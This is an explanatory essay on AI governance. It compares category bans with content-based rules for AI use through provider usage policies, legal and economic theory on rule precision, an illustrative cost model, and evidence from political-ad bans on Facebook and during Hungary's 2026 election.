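# Category bans versus content-based rules for governing how AI is used

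## What is a category ban, and what is a content-based rule?

Companies that offer AI models, legislatures, and the social media and advertising platforms where much AI-written material ends up all limit how people may use AI. Most of their rules are either category bans or content-based rules. A category ban excludes a whole class of users or a whole domain of use, regardless of what a particular output says. For example, a company might refuse customers in a certain country or forbid election campaigning. A content-based rule applies to a request, output or pattern of use because of what it says or does. For example, a company might forbid false claims about polling dates or the impersonation of a candidate. The provider is the company that offers the model or platform and enforces the rules on it. An AI developer usually puts its rules in a usage policy, also known as an acceptable use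 policy, which is part of its contract with customers.

A volunteer for a city council candidate might ask a chatbot to write a text message asking 4,000 past supporters for $20 each before Friday. In this example, the candidate and the deadline are real, and the money will go to the campaign.

At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the answer is no. Under its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, nobody may use its products for "scaled campaign messaging", meaning mass-produced or mass-distributed material for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The company lists campaign texts as an example, and they are forbidden even if they are honest. Messages tailored to individual supporters are also forbidden, even if a person reviews them before they go out. The volunteer may still ask for help with a speech that the candidate will deliver, or with the campaign's budget.

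Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would need to know more. Its *Usage Policy* prohibits false or misleading information about elections, material that falsely appears to come from a real campaign, and automated messages to voters at scale that conceal their artificial origin. The volunteer's text is true and comes from the campaign it names. It is harder to say whether the campaign conceals the text's origin if software sends out 4,000 machine-written texts signed "Dana, volunteer". Someone has to decide, and the wording of the text alone is not enough to go on.

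OpenAI's campaign rule is a use-domain ban, a category ban defined by what people use the system for, so it applies to everyone, whether or not they belong to an official campaign. A user-class ban is defined by who the user is. If OpenAI instead refused accounts to registered campaign committees, the volunteer's neighbour could still use the system to write the same text. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places Anthropic does not serve, such as China. Such a company may not use Claude even for harmless tasks like translating a menu. A provider can also check who users are in order to grant access, as in verified access, where it gives a restricted capability to users whose identity or profession it has checked.

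Most providers mix the two kinds of rule. Anthropic states that its policy does not categorically exclude any industry, but the policy includes a use-domain ban on using its models to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, even sound ones. A police department may still use Claude for legal research.

### Where a rule can act

A provider can apply a rule at several points between the opening of an account and the arrival of a message on a supporter's phone, and it can see different information at each point.

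At sign-up, a provider learns a little about a person and almost nothing about their plans. Anthropic asks new users for a phone number from a supported location (*Verify your phone number*). For certain capabilities and checks, it also asks for a physical government ID, possibly a live selfie and, for an organisation, its legal name, address and registration number (*Identity verification on Claude*). These details can help enforce a user-class ban, but they don't reveal that a volunteer plans to send campaign texts. OpenAI used to ask about use at this stage by requiring developers to register their applications, but it replaced that requirement with monitoring in November 2022, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026).

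A contract gives the provider only the customer's promise to follow the rules. Still, Klyman points out in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that a clear policy can restrain people despite gaps in enforcement, since most companies and individual users are not bad actors. The contract also gives the provider grounds to close an account later. When people download a model and run it on their own machines, the licence may be the developer's only means of applying its rule, and Klyman calls strict enforcement there "near impossible".

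Once the volunteer types the request, the provider can examine its wording with a classifier, a program that sorts requests, outputs, ads or accounts into kinds such as permitted and forbidden. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude. When one of them flags a conversation, the company can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The request and the output give different evidence. The request may state a purpose ("to our 4,000 past supporters") that is missing from the finished text, and the output may contain a false date that nobody asked for.

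The content of a request or response doesn't show what happens next. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate this with phishing, in which a fraudster emails people to lure them to a harmful page or attachment. The email itself is ordinary, and the harmful material is behind the link, outside what the model processes. They conclude that a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. This slightly overstates the case, because some fraudsters say what they are doing. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for exceptions such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, gives such exceptions more weight and argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it.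 But the original argument holds for messages whose harm depends on the sender or the link.

Scale is just as hard to see in a single exchange. A request for one fundraising text can look the same whether it will go to one phone or 4,000, though the account's history may show more. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to find conduct that breaks the rules only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question has innocent uses, but together they may point to an attack.

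To connect them, somebody must keep the data. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with its Fable 5 model for this reason, but many customers in regulated industries found that difficult. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* offers them an alternative in which the customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage, automated systems scan them for serious misuse, and the customer's staff receive the flags. Connecting the data can also be harder when another company builds a product on the model. Anthropic tells developers that they can choose whether to pass on identifiers for their own users. If they don't, thousands of people may look to the provider like one busy account.

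The provider cannot see most of what happens during distribution. When the campaign pastes its text into a bulk-messaging service, the chatbot's maker has no access to that service. OpenAI keeps political advertisements out of ChatGPT, which it can do because it runs that platform. On other platforms, it has to trace material back to its tools. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes invisible watermarks and signed metadata that let people check whether a picture came from its tools, but these don't cover plain text like the volunteer's. Investigators can sometimes trace text too. For OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the company traced text from ChatGPT to posts on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. An advertising platform, by contrast, can know who bought an ad and whom it reached, but not what anyone typed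 into a chatbot to get the wording.

### Evasion, overbreadth and verifiability

Both kinds of rule can be judged in practice by how easily people get around them, how much harmless activity they stop, and who can check that people follow them.

Evasion means doing the forbidden thing while escaping the rule. The volunteer could call the fundraising text a "community update", ask a friend with a different account, or go to another company's chatbot. User-class bans encourage evasion by proxy. Anthropic widened its ownership rule because companies from barred regions were reaching its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The Russian operators whom OpenAI caught had used VPNs, which make a connection seem to come from another country.

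Overbreadth is the extent to which a rule blocks activity that does not cause the harm its makers wanted to prevent, so it can't be judged until someone names that harm. If the aim is to stop voters from being deceived, a ban that blocks the volunteer's honest text is overbroad. OpenAI, however, says its campaign restrictions are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. Given that aim, the honest text is much closer to what the company meant to stop. Such a loose aim also makes it hard for a critic to show that the rule blocks too much.

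Verifiability is how well the provider, a regulator or an outsider can tell whether someone followed the rule. Some may be able to check much more than others. For example, OpenAI can search its own records for campaign texts, but a supporter who receives one has only the text, which doesn't show whether a person, ChatGPT or another model wrote it.

Besides these there are plain mistakes in applying a rule. A false positive is a permitted item that the provider wrongly flags, and a false negative is a forbidden item that it misses. Suppose the rule forbids deceptive campaign messages and a classifier enforces it:

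| | The message is honest | The message is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| **The classifier passes it** | Correct: the volunteer gets the text | False negative: a swindler posing as the campaign gets the same text and adds his own payment link |
| **The classifier flags it** | False positive: the volunteer's text, with its deadline and plea for money, resembles a scam | Correct: the classifier stops a text with a false polling date |

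Many classifiers produce a score, and the provider chooses the score at which to act. A lower threshold catches more swindlers and more volunteers.

False positives and overbreadth are easy to confuse. The rule forbids the volunteer's text, so OpenAI makes no mistake in blocking it, and any fault is in the rule. A provider could therefore report a tiny error rate for a ban that stops a lot of harmless work. Error counts can also miss evasion. If the swindler gives up on one provider and uses another company's model, the first provider records no false negative even though the fraud goes ahead.

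### Where the two kinds run together

A ban on political use can still require someone to read and weigh messages, because someone has to decide which ones are political. The European Union's law on political advertising, *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), is an example. Van Drunen explains in *What the Political Advertising Regulation Can Do for Researchers (and Vice Versa)* that a message counts as political if it is by, for or on behalf of a political actor, such as a candidate or a member of a government. Knowing who paid for the message will often be enough to decide. But the law exempts purely private or commercial messages, so when a local councillor advertises a tax-auditing business, someone must look at the advertisement to tell whether it is exempt.

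A message from anyone else also counts if it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of laws and regulations. An oil company's advertisement urging people to call their representatives about a pending regulation clearly qualifies. For less clear cases, the law lists factors such as timing, content, source and audience, but van Drunen finds them so broad that they give limited guidance. Advertisers must declare whether their ads are political, and the platforms that carry the ads need only check that the declaration is not "manifestly erroneous".

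A category ban spares the provider from judging content only when something other than the content can establish who or what belongs to the category. A passport, for example, can establish age or nationality. But under OpenAI's definition, whether a message is political depends on whether it advocates for or against a candidate, directly or by implication, and nobody can tell that without reading the message.

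This is partly why the labels are used inconsistently. Klyman classes bans on campaigning and lobbying as content-based prohibitions, separate from restrictions on end uses and industries. OpenAI had separate policies for use cases and content until it merged them in February 2023. American constitutional lawyers draw the line differently. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on a 2015 case about roadside signs, the Supreme Court considered a law content-based when it restricts speech by subject matter. A law against political messages would be content-based by that test, although it is a category ban in the sense that matters for AI policies.

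The overlap also runs the other way, because a rule against deception may depend on who is speaking. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write short comments for X. The comments complained that data centers were driving up families' electricity costs. Many Americans believe this and could have posted the same comments in good faith, and the posts linked to genuine news stories. The comments were deceptive because the people behind them were posing as Americans. OpenAI's evidence for that came from the accounts, whose users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and uploaded a work report about setting up social media accounts that would escape detection.

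## When can a crude rule beat a precise one?

OpenAI's campaign ban blocks the volunteer's honest text, and its drafters must have known it would block many others like it. Legal theorists and economists have long tried to explain why a sensible person would adopt a rule that gives the wrong answer in foreseeable cases. Their main texts were written decades before chatbots and deal with driving ages, airline pilots and Sunday drinking, but much of the reasoning applies to rules for AI use.

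### Rules that misfire

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, which condenses the argument of the longer book *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer (1991) argues that a rule starts as a generalisation that serves an underlying purpose. A law that sets the driving age at sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. The law is over-inclusive because it also stops some responsible fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets irresponsible adults drive. Similarly, a restaurant's "no dogs" sign is over-inclusive if it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive if it allows a customer to bring in a bear.

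Over-inclusiveness is another term for overbreadth. If OpenAI wanted only to prevent deception, a campaign ban would be over-inclusive because it would block the volunteer's honest text, much as a no-dogs rule keeps out a guide dog. The ban would also miss deceptive texts on other subjects, such as an appeal for a fake charity, much as the no-dogs rule lets in a bear.

Someone who applies a generalisation can treat it as a rule of thumb and drop it whenever it gives the wrong result, which Schauer calls particularistic decision-making. In his view, they have a rule only if they follow it even when it gives the wrong result. In *United States v. Locke*, the plaintiffs filed on December 31 under a badly drafted statute that set a deadline of "before December 31", and the Supreme Court held them to the wording. Schauer does not think a rule is defective just because it is over- or under-inclusive,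 as DeCew notes in a review of his book.

Schauer defends keeping a rule that sometimes gives bad results by pointing out that people who may depart from a rule also make mistakes. A police officer who could skip the court order for a wiretap whenever that seemed best would sometimes be right, and would sometimes listen in on someone harmless. We therefore have to compare the rule's errors with the errors officers would make without it, counting both how often they happen and how much damage they do. If the officers' errors are worse, the rule should stand, even though it sometimes fails. Similarly, a reviewer at an AI company who could approve any campaign text that looked honest would approve some texts from swindlers.

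Schauer also argues that rules can divide power between people with different jobs. The US Constitution sets the minimum age for senators at thirty. Congress might correctly believe that thirty-five would work better now, but it lacks the authority to change the rule. Schauer thinks such rules serve little purpose where a single decision-maker both writes and applies them. An AI company does both, so this argument is weaker for a company than for a state. It still has some force inside the company, where a few people write the policy and many reviewers apply it.

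Schauer accepts that the comparison of errors can favor either side, and even has some sympathy for the view that people overestimate how often officials get things wrong. Exceptions raise a more awkward objection. Schauer thinks that American judges give rules strong but not absolute weight, and set a rule aside when the result would be bad enough. But a judge seems to need to examine the whole case to know whether the result is bad enough, and then the rule has saved no work. Schauer tentatively suggests that a quick look will do, and that the judge can follow the rule unless something plainly wrong stands out. That works for the guide dog, which wears a harness, but much less well for the volunteer's text, which at a glance looks the same as the swindler's.

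### The price of precision

Mistakes are only part of a rule's economic costs. Ehrlich and Posner (1974) applied economics to rulemaking in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, and Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* built loosely on their classification of the costs. Diver's main example is a regulator who wants airline pilots to retire when the risk of accidents outweighs the cost of replacing them. The regulator could ban pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday, as an American rule did at the time, or ban anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". It could also publish tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements, and disqualify pilots with certain combinations.

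Diver considers four criteria. The age limit does well on compliance, since a pilot can hardly claim to have misunderstood it and gains little by trying to evade it. It is also quick to apply, because checking a birth date takes a minute, while arguing about unreasonable risk can take months. It does badly on over- and under-inclusion, because it grounds healthy sixty-year-olds and may let some unfit younger pilots keep flying. The fourth criterion is the work of making the rule, which includes research and getting people to agree. Vague wording often has the advantage here, because committee members who disagree about where to draw the line can still agree to prohibit unreasonable risk.

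Vague wording also leads to errors, because inspectors may read it differently even when it matches the regulator's aim on paper. Diver calls these errors of misapplication and contrasts them with errors of misspecification, where the inspector applies the rule correctly but the rule itself is wrong. A clearer rule tends to replace misapplication with misspecification, which for a provider means fewer false positives but more overbreadth.

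Diver also gives the main objection to the age limit. People hurt by an arbitrary rule will ask for exceptions, and handling their requests can use up many of the resources the regulator hoped to save. The exception is also no easier to write than the rule. An exception for pilots who are "reasonably healthy" is vague, while one for pilots who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying a plane.

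Diver distrusts general conclusions about how precise rules should be, but thinks some circumstances favour one kind of rule. Agencies with very large caseloads tend to adopt clear, simple rules, and Diver also expects clear rules for offences that are easy to conceal. Flexible or more intricate rules make more sense where misclassification is very costly. One of Diver's examples is speech, which American courts protect partly because it is often worth more to society than to the speaker. All of these circumstances apply to a chatbot company, which handles an enormous number of requests, has some users who hide what they are doing, and mostly judges speech. The company would have to quantify the costs before it could use Diver's framework to choose between clear and flexible rules.

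The choice between a crude rule and a precise one differs from the legal distinction between rules and standards, though the two are easy to confuse. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines the legal distinction by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or official gives a standard its content afterwards, when judging what people did. For example, a rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, whereas a standard would forbid releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide whether a particular chemical was one. Lawmakers do the research for the list once, but under the standard, factory owners and courts have to do it repeatedly. The list therefore saves work if the question comes up often, while the standard may take less work if it rarely does.

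A standard need not be more precise than a rule. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, points out that tax codes are far more detailed than anything a jury would come up with if simply asked what tax a person should pay. Nobody has unlimited time for each case, so people applying a standard can't take everything relevant into account, although it is often assumed that they do. Content-based rules for AI have the same limit. The precision of a ban on deceptive election messages depends on the reviewer or classifier applying it, even though the ban sounds more precise than one on campaign texts.

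People can devise complicated schemes to get around simple rules, as Kaplow illustrates with tax. A more complicated tax rule can cost less overall if it makes these schemes pointless and people stop paying for them. Campaigns could similarly get around a simple ban on campaign texts by asking for "community updates".

### Violations that anyone can see

Economists generally prefer taxing a harmful activity to banning it, because a tax lets the people who value the activity most continue and pay for the damage. Yet governments ban many things, and Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, explain this by the cost of catching violators. Their simplest example is a ban on Sunday liquor sales, one of the American "blue laws" that restrict business on Sundays. A Sunday tax would let people who badly wanted a bottle that day pay extra for it. But a shop could record its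 Sunday sales as Saturday sales, and an inspector would have to check the books to find out. If the law bans Sunday sales, the inspector only has to drive past, and any passer-by who sees the shop open can complain.

Glaeser and Shleifer's formal model uses pollution. Some firms create more benefit than their pollution does harm, and others create less. An enforcer gains something, such as a promotion, from each proven violation. Under a ban, the enforcer pays only to prove a violation. Under a tax, the enforcer must also spend money to find out who hasn't paid. Suppose that a proven violation is worth 10 to the enforcer, that proof costs 4, and that the search costs 8. Enforcing the ban brings a gain of 6. Enforcing the tax brings a loss of 2, so nobody does it, and every firm pollutes freely. The ban closes the good firms along with the bad ones, but it is still the better policy, because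 they assume that the industry as a whole does more harm than good when unrestrained. If the search cost only 3, enforcing the tax would be worthwhile, and the tax would be the better policy because it would keep the good firms open.

In *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (1997), Kaplow and Shavell argue that a tax does better than a quantity limit whenever the state can match the tax to the harm, or can adjust it after learning that the rate is wrong. Their argument is about what the state knows about harms and costs. Glaeser and Shleifer are concerned with whether the state can tell who has broken the law, and even a perfectly designed tax does little good if the state can't tell who owes it.

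Glaeser and Shleifer argue that paying enforcers more to make the search worthwhile would also tempt them to bring bad cases. They concede that crude limits encourage people to find ways around them. When Mexico restricted its banks' borrowing abroad, the banks borrowed anyway through elaborate swap contracts with Western firms.

A content-based rule, like the tax, is meant to let the worthwhile cases through. It is harder to find an equivalent of the open liquor store. Recipients can't tell which texts came from ChatGPT, so they can give OpenAI little help with enforcement. Finding the political messages also requires reading them, which is already much of the work of enforcing a content-based rule. The argument also holds only if the activity as a whole does more harm than good when left alone, which is far from obvious for campaign texts.

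### An illustrative cost model

A small calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, can account for errors, evasion and enforcement together. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for fundraising texts, and 20 of them are swindlers. The provider can either ban such texts or use a content-based rule meant to catch the swindlers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| h | Number of harmful uses | 20 |
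| l | Number of legitimate uses | 980 |
| H | Harm of one harmful use | Left open |
| B | Benefit of one legitimate use | Left open |
| e | Share of harmful users who carry on despite the ban | 0.1, then 0.6 |
| d | Share of legitimate users who carry on despite the ban | 0 |
| m | Share of harmful uses that the content-based rule misses | 0.2 |
| f | Share of legitimate uses that the content-based rule wrongly blocks | 0.05 |
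| c | Extra cost of running the content-based rule | 0 |

The ban costs society ehH in harm that still happens, plus (1 − d)lB in legitimate benefits lost. The content-based rule costs mhH + flB + c. With the terms rearranged, the ban is cheaper when

(m − e)hH + c > (1 − d − f)lB

A category ban beats a content-based rule when the extra harm it prevents, plus the money it saves, exceeds the extra legitimate benefit it destroys.

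Suppose first that only a tenth of the swindlers get around the ban, so e = 0.1. Two of them succeed, compared with four under the content-based rule. The ban blocks all 980 honest texts and the content-based rule blocks 49, so the ban prevents two more frauds but blocks 931 more honest texts. It is worth having only if 2H is greater than 931B, so one fraud must do more than about 466 times as much harm as one honest text does good. This is possible if the swindler empties pensioners' bank accounts and the volunteer could have written the text by hand in ten minutes.

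Now suppose e = 0.6. Twelve swindlers get around the ban and four get past the content-based rule. The ban now lets through eight more frauds and still blocks 931 more honest texts, so it is worse on both counts. The ban's disadvantage grows as H rises. If one fraud does 1,000 times as much harm as an honest text does good, the total loss is 12,980B under the ban and 4,049B under the content-based rule.

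The reason is that H is multiplied by the difference between m and e. Higher stakes therefore favour the ban if swindlers evade it less often than they evade the content check, and count against it if they evade it more often. The ratio of harm to benefit needed to justify the ban rises steeply as e rises towards m. It is about 233 if nobody evades the ban, 466 at e = 0.1 and 4,655 at e = 0.19, and at e = 0.2 no ratio is high enough. Anyone who defends a ban by citing the severity of the harm must therefore first show that the ban would stop more of it than the alternative. The history of political advertising bans gives some evidence on how easily people evade such rules.

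Running costs can reverse the usual intuition about stakes. If e stays at 0.6 but the content-based rule costs an extra 2,000B to run, the ban is cheaper as long as H is below about 134B. So a leaky ban can make sense for a minor nuisance that isn't worth careful checking, but it becomes a bad choice as the harm grows.

The value of d affects the ratio that the ban needs. If e is again 0.1 and half of the honest volunteers ignore the ban and get their texts anyway, the ratio falls from about 466 to about 221. It falls because the ban does less damage when honest people break it, which is a poor argument for the ban.

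These results assume that the ban replaces the content check, but a provider could use both. If evading one were independent of evading the other, then at e = 0.6 only 12% of the swindlers would get past both, or 2.4 on average instead of 4. Adding the ban would prevent 1.6 frauds but block 931 honest texts, which would be worthwhile if H were more than about 582 times B. High stakes can therefore justify adding even a ban that most swindlers evade. But independence is a generous assumption, since a swindler who knows how to get around a ban probably also knows how to word a message to pass the content check. If the four who evade the content check would also evade the ban, adding it would prevent no more frauds.

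### What the numbers leave out

The model fixes the number of swindlers, so it leaves out deterrence. A clear ban, or the prospect of losing an account, might deter some of them. A content check could instead encourage repeated attempts, because swindlers learn at once whether their wording works. If each attempt had an independent one-in-five chance of passing, about half the swindlers would succeed within three tries.

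The value of e should also include swindlers who switch to another company's chatbot, because their victims lose just as much money. Suppose e starts at 0.1 and half of the swindlers stopped by either rule commit the fraud with another tool. The true values of e and m are then 0.55 and 0.6, and the ratio the ban needs doubles to 931. If honest users switch in the same proportion, the ratio drops back to 466, because the ban then harms them less too.

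A provider pays for the classifier and may face bad headlines over a fraud, while the volunteer bears most of the loss from a blocked text. The provider may therefore choose a ban when a content-based rule would be better for society. If the blocked users are large paying customers, it has the opposite incentive. Glaeser and Shleifer's enforcer has a similar bias, because it cares about proven violations and not about whether the polluter was worth keeping open.

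Multiplying l by B counts every blocked text as an equal loss, but a Senate campaign with paid writers can do without a chatbot more easily than a council candidate with one volunteer. Two rules can therefore have the same total loss even if one puts nearly all of it on the smaller campaign.

Finally, people value rules they can predict. Kaplow (1997) observes that when finding out what the law requires is expensive, people with little to gain may give up, and people with a lot to gain may go ahead without finding out. Under a vague rule against concealing a text's artificial origin, a cautious volunteer might never ask the chatbot. That loss wouldn't appear in f, which counts only requests the provider wrongly blocks. Schauer thinks arguments from certainty and predictability are often overstated. A campaign ban is predictable only if users can tell what counts as campaigning. The volunteer's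 fundraising text clearly counts, but a newsletter that praises the candidate's work on the library without mentioning the election is harder to classify.

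## Did bans on political advertising keep political ads off the platforms?

In the cost model, the value of a ban depends heavily on how many harmful users carry on despite it. Political advertising is a good place to look for real figures on this, because several platforms have banned it since 2019 and most of them keep public libraries of the ads they carry, where researchers can search for political ads that ran despite the ban.

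### The bans and the law behind the latest ones

Twitter stopped selling political ads worldwide in November 2019. It began to relax the ban in January 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, and by that August candidates and parties in the United States could advertise there again. TikTok also introduced a ban in 2019 and has kept it. The ban also covers paying a creator to support or oppose a politician, according to Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026). Facebook tried a temporary ban around the 2020 American presidential election. It refused new political ads in the week before the vote on November 3, and all political ads from November 4 until March 4, 2021, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*.

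The latest bans cover the whole European Union. Google finished withdrawing from political advertising there on September 22, 2025, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, followed on October 6. Regulation (EU) 2024/900, on the transparency and targeting of political advertising (TTPA), took effect on October 10.

The TTPA allows political ads, but platforms that sell them must label them, archive them and publish information on spending and targeting (Carolan, 2026, *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*). Advertisers may not use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or political beliefs, to choose who sees an ad. Sponsors from outside the EU may not pay for ads in the three months before an EU election or referendum. The law doesn't apply to unpaid posts, according to Politis' *Meta to Halt Paid Political Advertising Across the EU Starting October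 6*.

Google and Meta went further than the law required, since they could have kept selling political ads under these conditions. In its announcement, *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU*, Meta called the requirements "unworkable". It objected particularly to the limits on targeting, and said it had no guarantee that regulators would accept its advertising product even if it rebuilt it. Its ban also covers ads about social issues. Politicians can still post on Facebook, but they can't pay to have more people see their posts.

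*The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025) points out that Google and Meta still have to decide which ads are political so that they can refuse them. Campaigns now have less reason to declare their ads, because a declared ad, which could run with a label under the old rules, can't run at all. The political ads that remain are therefore mostly ones whose buyers didn't declare them.

### What Facebook missed in 2020

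The largest study of how well a platform finds undeclared political ads predates the European bans. At the time, Facebook usually allowed political ads but required advertisers to confirm their identity, declare their ads and name whoever paid. It also had to find undeclared political ads and take them down, as a platform must do under a ban.

In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) measured how well Facebook enforced its policy on political ads. They copied ads from Facebook's public Ad Library about once a day from July 2020 to February 2021, and checked each ad again 14 days after first seeing it to see whether Facebook had acted. They followed only advertisers that had run at least one ad Facebook listed as political. This gave them 215,030 advertisers, with 4.2 million ads that Facebook listed as political and 29.6 million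 that it did not.

Advertisers themselves had declared nearly all of the 4.2 million ads. Facebook detected 72,678 undeclared ads after they had started running, and the researchers found another 116,963 that it had missed, 61% more than it had detected.

That comparison uses two different groups of advertisers. The detected ads came from all kinds of advertisers and include some that Facebook wrongly flagged as political, while the missed ads came only from pages that clearly belonged to political actors, such as candidates and parties. Facebook required those pages to declare every ad they ran, so the researchers could count an undeclared ad as a violation without judging its content. Facebook probably missed more than 116,963 ads, because that count leaves out undeclared ads about social issues from charities or companies.

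The figure is cleaner for the clearly political pages alone, which ran 122,973 undeclared ads. Facebook caught 6,010 of them, or 4.9%. The same pages declared about 95% of all the ads they ran, which is how Facebook knew about most political ads.

Facebook missed less than 1% of the ads from political pages in the United States, compared with about 45% in Malaysia. The American rate was low because American campaigns nearly always declared their ads. Facebook was slightly worse at catching undeclared ads in the United States than it was worldwide, finding only 416 of the 11,356 that American political pages failed to declare, or 3.7%.

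Facebook should have easily caught some of the ads it missed. Candidates and parties registered for Brazil's 2020 municipal elections ran 7,607 ads that Facebook missed, although they had supplied a registration number that Facebook could have matched against the official list.

These figures leave out Facebook's first check, which happens before an ad runs. The company said that in the months before election day it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States from advertisers who hadn't completed its authorization process. Some of those advertisers may have resubmitted the same ad until it passed, so the number doesn't show how many ads Facebook stopped for good. Still, Le Pochat and colleagues measured only the ads that got past that check, so Facebook's overall record must be better than 4.9%.

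Facebook also took down many ads that weren't political. Three of the researchers applied Facebook's own definition to a random sample of 300 American ads that Facebook had detected as political. They agreed that 166, or 55%, were not political and that 65 were. They could not agree on the other 69. Many of the disputed ads concerned social issues, where Facebook's definition depends on whether the ad tries to influence public opinion. In others the politics was incidental, as when a candidate's yard sign appeared in a photograph of a house for sale. The clear mistakes included ads for a shop called Mayors. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes a Las Vegas Ford dealer's ad inviting people to look at its new models.

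Three people who had studied the definition disagreed on nearly a quarter of the ads, so the classifier's error rate depends partly on who judges its decisions. The 55% figure also comes from the United States alone, and the worldwide estimate of 40,191 wrongly detected ads assumes the same rate holds everywhere.

Facebook briefly banned political ads during its American pause. Le Pochat and colleagues found 1,018 advertisers that had run only declared political ads before the election and then ran 71,426 undeclared ads after it. The researchers inferred from each advertiser's history that these ads were "very likely political" but did not read them all, so some may not have been. They also examined the 75 advertisers that Facebook had caught most often and found five that stopped declaring their ads when the pause began. These five sold T-shirts with political messages or campaigned on civil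 rights and the environment. Facebook took down 3% of the ads they ran after the election.

American advertisers ran the most political ads in the data and spent the most on them until the pause began, which suggests that many of them did stop. The 71,426 ads therefore don't show that the pause failed altogether.

Advertisers faced few consequences for breaking the rules. Facebook detected undeclared political ads from 13,900 pages, but only 458 of those pages later disappeared. The 75 advertisers it caught most often all continued to publish ads.

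### Hungary's election without political ads

The first big test of the European bans was Hungary's parliamentary election of April 12, 2026, in which Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, lost to the opposition TISZA party led by Péter Magyar. Fidesz had depended on online advertising more than almost any other party in Europe. In the first nine months of 2025, advertisers in Hungary spent about €10.6 million on political ads on Google and Meta, 87% of it from the government, Fidesz politicians and organizations close to them.

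Most of this advertising stopped. Hunyadi and colleagues at the Budapest research institute Political Capital found in December 2025 that most of the major political advertisers had no active ads, or had ads that were far less political than before. In *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a brief published by the European Digital Media Observatory, the fact-checking site Lakmusz also reported that the volume of political advertising on Meta fell after the ban.

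Neither gives a total for the period after the ban. Meta publishes spending figures only for ads it has classified as political, so nobody outside the company can add up the money spent on the ones it missed. The evidence for the fall is that researchers checked the pages that used to advertise and found little advertising there.

Fidesz's behaviour suggests that the bans limited its paid reach. The party organized tens of thousands of supporters into groups that liked and shared its posts, partly to make up for the lost ads. It would have had little need for these groups if it could still have bought the same reach. Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the "post-reality" and post-advertisement era* (2026) reports that the groups increased Fidesz's reach only modestly and that paid ads had reached far more people.

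Some Fidesz candidates nevertheless kept buying ads under their own names. Lakmusz's *Despite Meta's ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026) reports a count by Political Capital, which searched Meta's ad library for ads from the party's 106 constituency candidates. Fourteen of them placed 181 ads between January 1 and 25. Meta classified 19 as political and removed them after they had started running, but it did not remove the other 162.

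Political Capital treated every ad from a candidate's page as political. That is close to the TTPA's definition, but the count includes some mild material. One of the 14, Zsolt Papp, also heads the National Chamber of Agriculture and often appeared in his ads in that role. Meta removed one of his ads, about the chamber's work with an animal protection foundation. Another candidate, Zita Kelei, advertised two similar posts about opinion polls, and Meta removed only one. Lakmusz could see no difference between the ads Meta removed and those it allowed.

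These ads should have been the easiest to stop, because the candidates' names were public and Meta could have blocked their pages without reading the ads.

The National Resistance Movement, a group close to the government, was harder to match with a list of candidates. In the eight weeks after October 10 it launched 76 Facebook ads for eight AI-generated videos, including one that showed Magyar in a straitjacket. Meta removed 47 of the ads, ten of which had been active for less than an hour and 18 for at least a week. The group ran 30 versions of an ad for one video, differing only in target audience, and Meta classified 21 of them as political and nine as non-political. Liberties reports that by late March the group had spent at least €200,000 on 183 ads, and that Meta had classified 84% of them as political. That is little compared with what advertisers spent before the ban, but the most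 popular of the eight videos had 28 million views, in a country of fewer than ten million people. A similar video that the group didn't advertise had 28,000 views.

#### One page, five videos, 121 ads

*The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár et al., 2026) describes a Facebook page named Kutyakalandok, or "Dog Adventures". Its unidentified operators set it up in February 2026 and published only ads on it. They ran 121 ads for five AI-generated videos, all aimed at one constituency with about 76,000 registered voters. The videos urged opposition supporters to choose the tiny Two-Tailed Dog Party over TISZA, which could have helped Fidesz by splitting the opposition vote. The Two-Tailed Dog Party denied any connection with the page.

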